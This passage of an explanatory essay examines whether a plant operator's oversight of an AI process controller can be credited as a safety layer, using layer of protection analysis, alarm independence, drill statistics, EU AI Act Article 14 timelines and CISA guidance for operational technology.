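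In the fast case, the operator still has a working button that cuts the feed, but it takes effect too late. This makes it a "pseudo-option", the term Sterz and colleagues use for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button.

An operator can have the wrong intentions for oversight without any ill will. A needless feed cut loses 10 hours of production, which everyone at the plant will notice, but a prevented accident may go unnoticed. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who have to file a report after every override may leave a wrong output alone if they think they couldn't justify changing it.

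The four conditions are deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power is enough, because that depends on the setting. For a process plant, the engineers' method helps determine how much is enough.

### The credit for responding to an alarm

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often an accident will get past all of a plant's safeguards. The analyst starts with the yearly frequency of a fault, f₀, and multiplies it by the probability that each independent safeguard fails when the plant needs it:

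f = f₀ · P₁ · P₂ · …

An operator's response to an alarm is commonly assigned a probability of failure (P) of 0.1, which reduces risk tenfold. Suppose the reactor's cooling fails once in 10 years and the automatic shutdown fails once in 100 demands. If the operator's response is counted, the reactor overheats dangerously 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years, compared with once in 1,000 years if it isn't.

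The plant must meet the requirements for this credit separately for each alarm. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) sets out those requirements as safety consultants apply them. The alarm and the response must not share a component with the cause of the fault or with another credited safeguard. Operators need a written guide to the response, and everyone who might be on shift, including stand-ins, needs training in it. The plant must also test the response regularly, keep the results and have the testing audited. Teaching slides from Purdue University add that the alarm must sound where somebody is always present, and that the operator should have about 20 minutes to respond.

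#### Is 7 minutes enough?

Bridges and colleagues accept less than Purdue's 20 minutes, but they want more than 5 minutes for a response from the control room and more than 10 if somebody has to go out into the plant. Their quick check also uses fixed decision times, because analysts' estimates vary so much. It allows 5 minutes for a clear alarm in a simple process and 10 where the operator has to work out the cause. The 10-minute diagnosis time comes from older nuclear data, which suggest that control room staff have a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis after 10 minutes and 99% after 40.

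Noticing the reactor's alarm takes 1 minute and cutting the feed takes 1.5. Allowing 5 minutes for the decision brings the total to 7.5 minutes, but the operator has only 7, so the response to the slow fault narrowly fails the quick check. The plant can still try to show by calculation or drills that the response counts as a safeguard. Bridges and colleagues require calculation or drills anyway for any response with less than 15 minutes available.

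The holding action described earlier, immediately cutting the feed by a fifth, would extend the time to 21 minutes and satisfy both sets of rules. But if the AI controller makes the cut, the operator's credit depends on the controller working properly. A simple automatic rule in separate equipment would be better.

Under all of these rules, the operator's response to the fast fault cannot be counted as a safeguard, and a few fast faults can account for most of the total risk. Suppose that one cooling failure in five heats the reactor at 5 °C a minute, and that the operator's response does count as a safeguard for the others.

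| Fault | Times a year | Operator fails | Shutdown fails | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00008 |
| Fast | 0.02 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

The total accident rate is one in about 3,600 years instead of one in 10,000, and the fast faults cause 71% of the accidents. Further operator training would not reduce the risk from those faults.

#### What can spoil the credit

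The calculation that Bridges and colleagues use starts from a lowest possible error rate of 0.0008 and multiplies it by factors for practice, fatigue, procedures and so on. The practice factor is

PF = (250/n)^0.6 + 0.4·(n/1000)²

where n is the number of times a year that each operator drills the response or carries it out for real. With one drill a year PF is about 27, and if everything else is up to standard the operator fails about 2% of the time. Slight fatigue doubles this. A procedure that is 75% accurate or worse multiplies it by 20. Bridges and colleagues list both as normal for the process industry, and together they raise the failure rate to 88%. An obvious diagnosis would bring it down to 18%, which is still too high for the credit. If the diagnosis is not obvious, even monthly drills leave it at about 20%.

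The factors are based partly on the consultants' own data, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. Still, the factors suggest that correcting a bad procedure can help more than drilling people in it.

Drills give more direct evidence. Staff at three companies handed randomly chosen operators a card describing an alarm and timed the response. The operators passed all 98 tests, which covered 12 alarms. Their average times were 2.2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes. Together, these results suggest a failure rate below about 3%. But each alarm had only 5 to 12 tests, and five passes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of 45%. A plant needs 29 passes in a row to show with 95% confidence that one particular response fails less than one time in ten.

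Bridges and colleagues think a sample of alarms is enough, because operators performed similarly across alarms. That is reasonable for testing whether operators can carry out known steps. But the drills used a card in place of the alarm, so they did not test whether an operator would notice the alarm during an alarm flood.

In *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, Logerot (2022) asks whether plants that claim credit for an operator's response to an alarm do enough to secure a 90% chance of success. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* reports that many safety practitioners struggle to decide how much credit an alarm deserves, and that some are very conservative.

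### When the AI controller and the alarm share parts

When an AI controls the process, whether the operator's oversight still counts as a safeguard depends mostly on whether the alarms are independent of the controller. If both rely on the same broken thermometer and it reads low, the controller will close the cooling valve and the alarm will stay silent while the reactor heats up. The operator's skill won't matter, because nothing will prompt a response.

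| Situation | Credit for the operator's response to the alarm |
|---|---|
| The cooling water pump fails, and the alarm shares nothing with the controller | Yes, if the other conditions hold |
| A broken thermometer misleads the controller, and the alarm uses the same one | None |
| The alarm has its own thermometer, but one software fault could stop both it and the controller | None for that fault |
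| The plant already counts the control system as a safeguard, and the alarm runs on it | Normally none |
| The operator approved the controller's wrong move | None for that operator |

The last row follows from a general rule in LOPA. If an operator's error causes a problem, the analyst assumes that the same operator won't correct it, because whatever caused the error, such as fatigue or a wrong belief, may still be present. Purdue's slides likewise allow credit for the operator only once. A plant therefore can't count an operator's approval of each move as one safeguard and the same operator's alarm response as another. This restriction matters even more if approval has become a habit.

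Even a small overlap is enough to lose the credit. If a share s of the dangerous faults also disables the alarm, the operator's response fails with probability

P = s + (1 − s)·0.1

If s is 5%, P is 14.5%, already above the 10% limit. If s is 30%, P is 37%, and the risk reduction is less than threefold rather than tenfold.

Bridges and colleagues make an exception for the main circuit board of the ordinary control system, which several loops may share. Extending that exception to an AI controller's software without separate evidence would be risky, because engineers may retrain the controller and change its behaviour while the rest of the control system stays the same.

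Explanations can also make the operator's judgment depend on the controller. Suppose the alarm has its own thermometer and sounds correctly, but the controller, still relying on the broken one, reports that the reactor is cool and the alarm false. The operator's diagnosis then depends on the broken thermometer, even though the alarm hardware is independent of it. For the operator's oversight to still count as a safeguard, the written guide should require the operator to check a measurement that the controller doesn't use before reading the controller's explanation.

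An operator's response can be credited as a safeguard when it is one defined action after one defined alarm, but general supervision of an AI controller cannot. Bridges and colleagues exclude any response that requires the operator to diagnose a novel fault, and an instruction to "watch the AI and step in if necessary" defines neither the fault nor the response.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate in the circumstances, those people must be able to:

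- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Sterz and colleagues match the power to override and stop the system with causal power, and the requirements on understanding with epistemic access. Fitting intentions have no direct counterpart. Sterz and colleagues also criticise Article 14 for leaving out the system's inputs, which is a serious gap for an operator whose controller has a broken thermometer.

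Bringing a process plant to a "safe state" takes more than an off switch, because a reactor can keep heating after the AI controller stops. A safe halt would need a fallback, such as an ordinary control loop that takes over the valve.

#### Which controllers count as high-risk

The Act lists AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical infrastructure. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard counts six uses: digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Chemical reactors are not on the list, but AI in a chemical plant can still be high-risk under separate rules for products, for example as a safety component of pressure equipment that needs outside certification.

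The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. AI used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation or automation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

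It is unclear whether the definition covers a controller that saves steam at a gas plant. Its purpose is optimisation, but a wrong move could cause dangerous pressure. The supplier might argue that the shutdown system would catch a wrong move. An engineer using LOPA would answer that every extra demand on the shutdown system adds some risk, because the system occasionally fails. The definition doesn't specify how much added risk counts as danger.

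According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, draft guidelines from May 2026 require AI in critical infrastructure to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and they exclude functions that only inform or optimise. That draft predates the new definition. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) also state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

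#### The dates as of December 2026

| Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Measures to support the AI literacy of staff who use AI systems | In force |
| Article 14 for critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 for AI safety components in products | 2 August 2028 |
| New rules for AI in machinery, under separate legislation | By 2 August 2028 |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the critical infrastructure rules would have applied from 2 August 2026 without the Omnibus. No plant has to comply with Article 14 yet. The literacy duty already applies, but the Omnibus weakened it so that employers no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level.

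Many controllers may never come under Article 14. A system already in use when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A controller installed in 2027 could therefore run for decades without having to comply. For learned controllers, the exemption will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining as a significant design change.

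### Guidance for operational technology

In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from five other countries published voluntary guidance on using AI in operational technology, the computers and equipment that monitor or control physical processes. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), states that "humans are responsible for functional safety" and advises plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

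The agencies also warn that when AI acts directly on a process, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors and other points where a person can step in. The plant should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual control, and its emergency procedures should cover how to bypass a failed AI system. Operators should practise checking the AI's output by other means, including their own senses. The agencies say language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in such plants.

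This advice suits a control room better than Article 14 does, because it covers sensors and fallbacks. But it sets no minimum time for a human response, so a plant's managers could put a person in the loop for the fault that heats the reactor at 5 °C a minute and believe they had followed the advice.

### Final authority and blame

Some people consider a human with final authority indispensable, for both practical and ethical reasons. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes people as a fallback when AI fails and a way to preserve accountability and human judgment. In a plant, an operator may know that a technician is working on a sensor, and so recognise a false alarm that would otherwise shut down production. People can also respond to faults that no designer foresaw. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which people caught automated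 systems' errors.

Critics answer that authority is worth little without time and information. Before the first 737 MAX crash, pilots had final authority over the aircraft, but most had never heard of MCAS. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Other critics reviewed by Sterz and colleagues share Bainbridge's objection to having people check a system meant to outperform them, and suspect that oversight sometimes serves to legitimise a flawed system.

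According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. An operator who could have cut the feed in time, knew this and chose not to is responsible for the result. An operator facing the fast fault is not responsible, even if their job description gives them final authority. The engineers who set the alarm at 95 °C may be responsible if they knew such a fault was possible and had months to add automatic protection. Sterz and colleagues caution against reading this as a theory of legal responsibility, so a court might decide differently.

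Both sides could agree to count an operator as a safeguard if the operator has both authority and the means to use it. They disagree about what to do when the means are missing. A defender would keep the operator in charge, since a small chance of rescue is better than none. A critic would reply that the plant may then leave out automatic protection it needs because the operator is already counted as a safeguard.

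Critics want evidence that people can oversee a system effectively before anyone relies on them to do so. A convincing test for the reactor would put its regular shift operators through a series of unannounced simulator sessions, with a normal load of other alarms and a controller that sometimes makes a mistake. The test should count needless interventions as well as missed errors. Twenty-nine successes in a row would support the tenfold credit for one type of mistake.

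Defenders of operator oversight can point to records of real interventions, especially those that prevented something the automatic equipment would have missed. Suppliers could help by publishing such records from plants like Fadhili, including interventions that made matters worse. Defenders ought to change their minds if, across a group of plants, automatic protection alone coped with unforeseen faults as well as experienced crews do. Such faults are rare, so this evidence will accumulate slowly.

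Until then, a plant can leave the operator in charge without counting the operator's oversight as a safeguard. Engineers would design the reactor's automatic protection to work without the operator, and claim credit only for alarm responses that operators have successfully demonstrated in drills. They should also state in writing that the shutdown system is responsible for handling the fast fault, so that after an accident nobody can blame the operator for being too slow.
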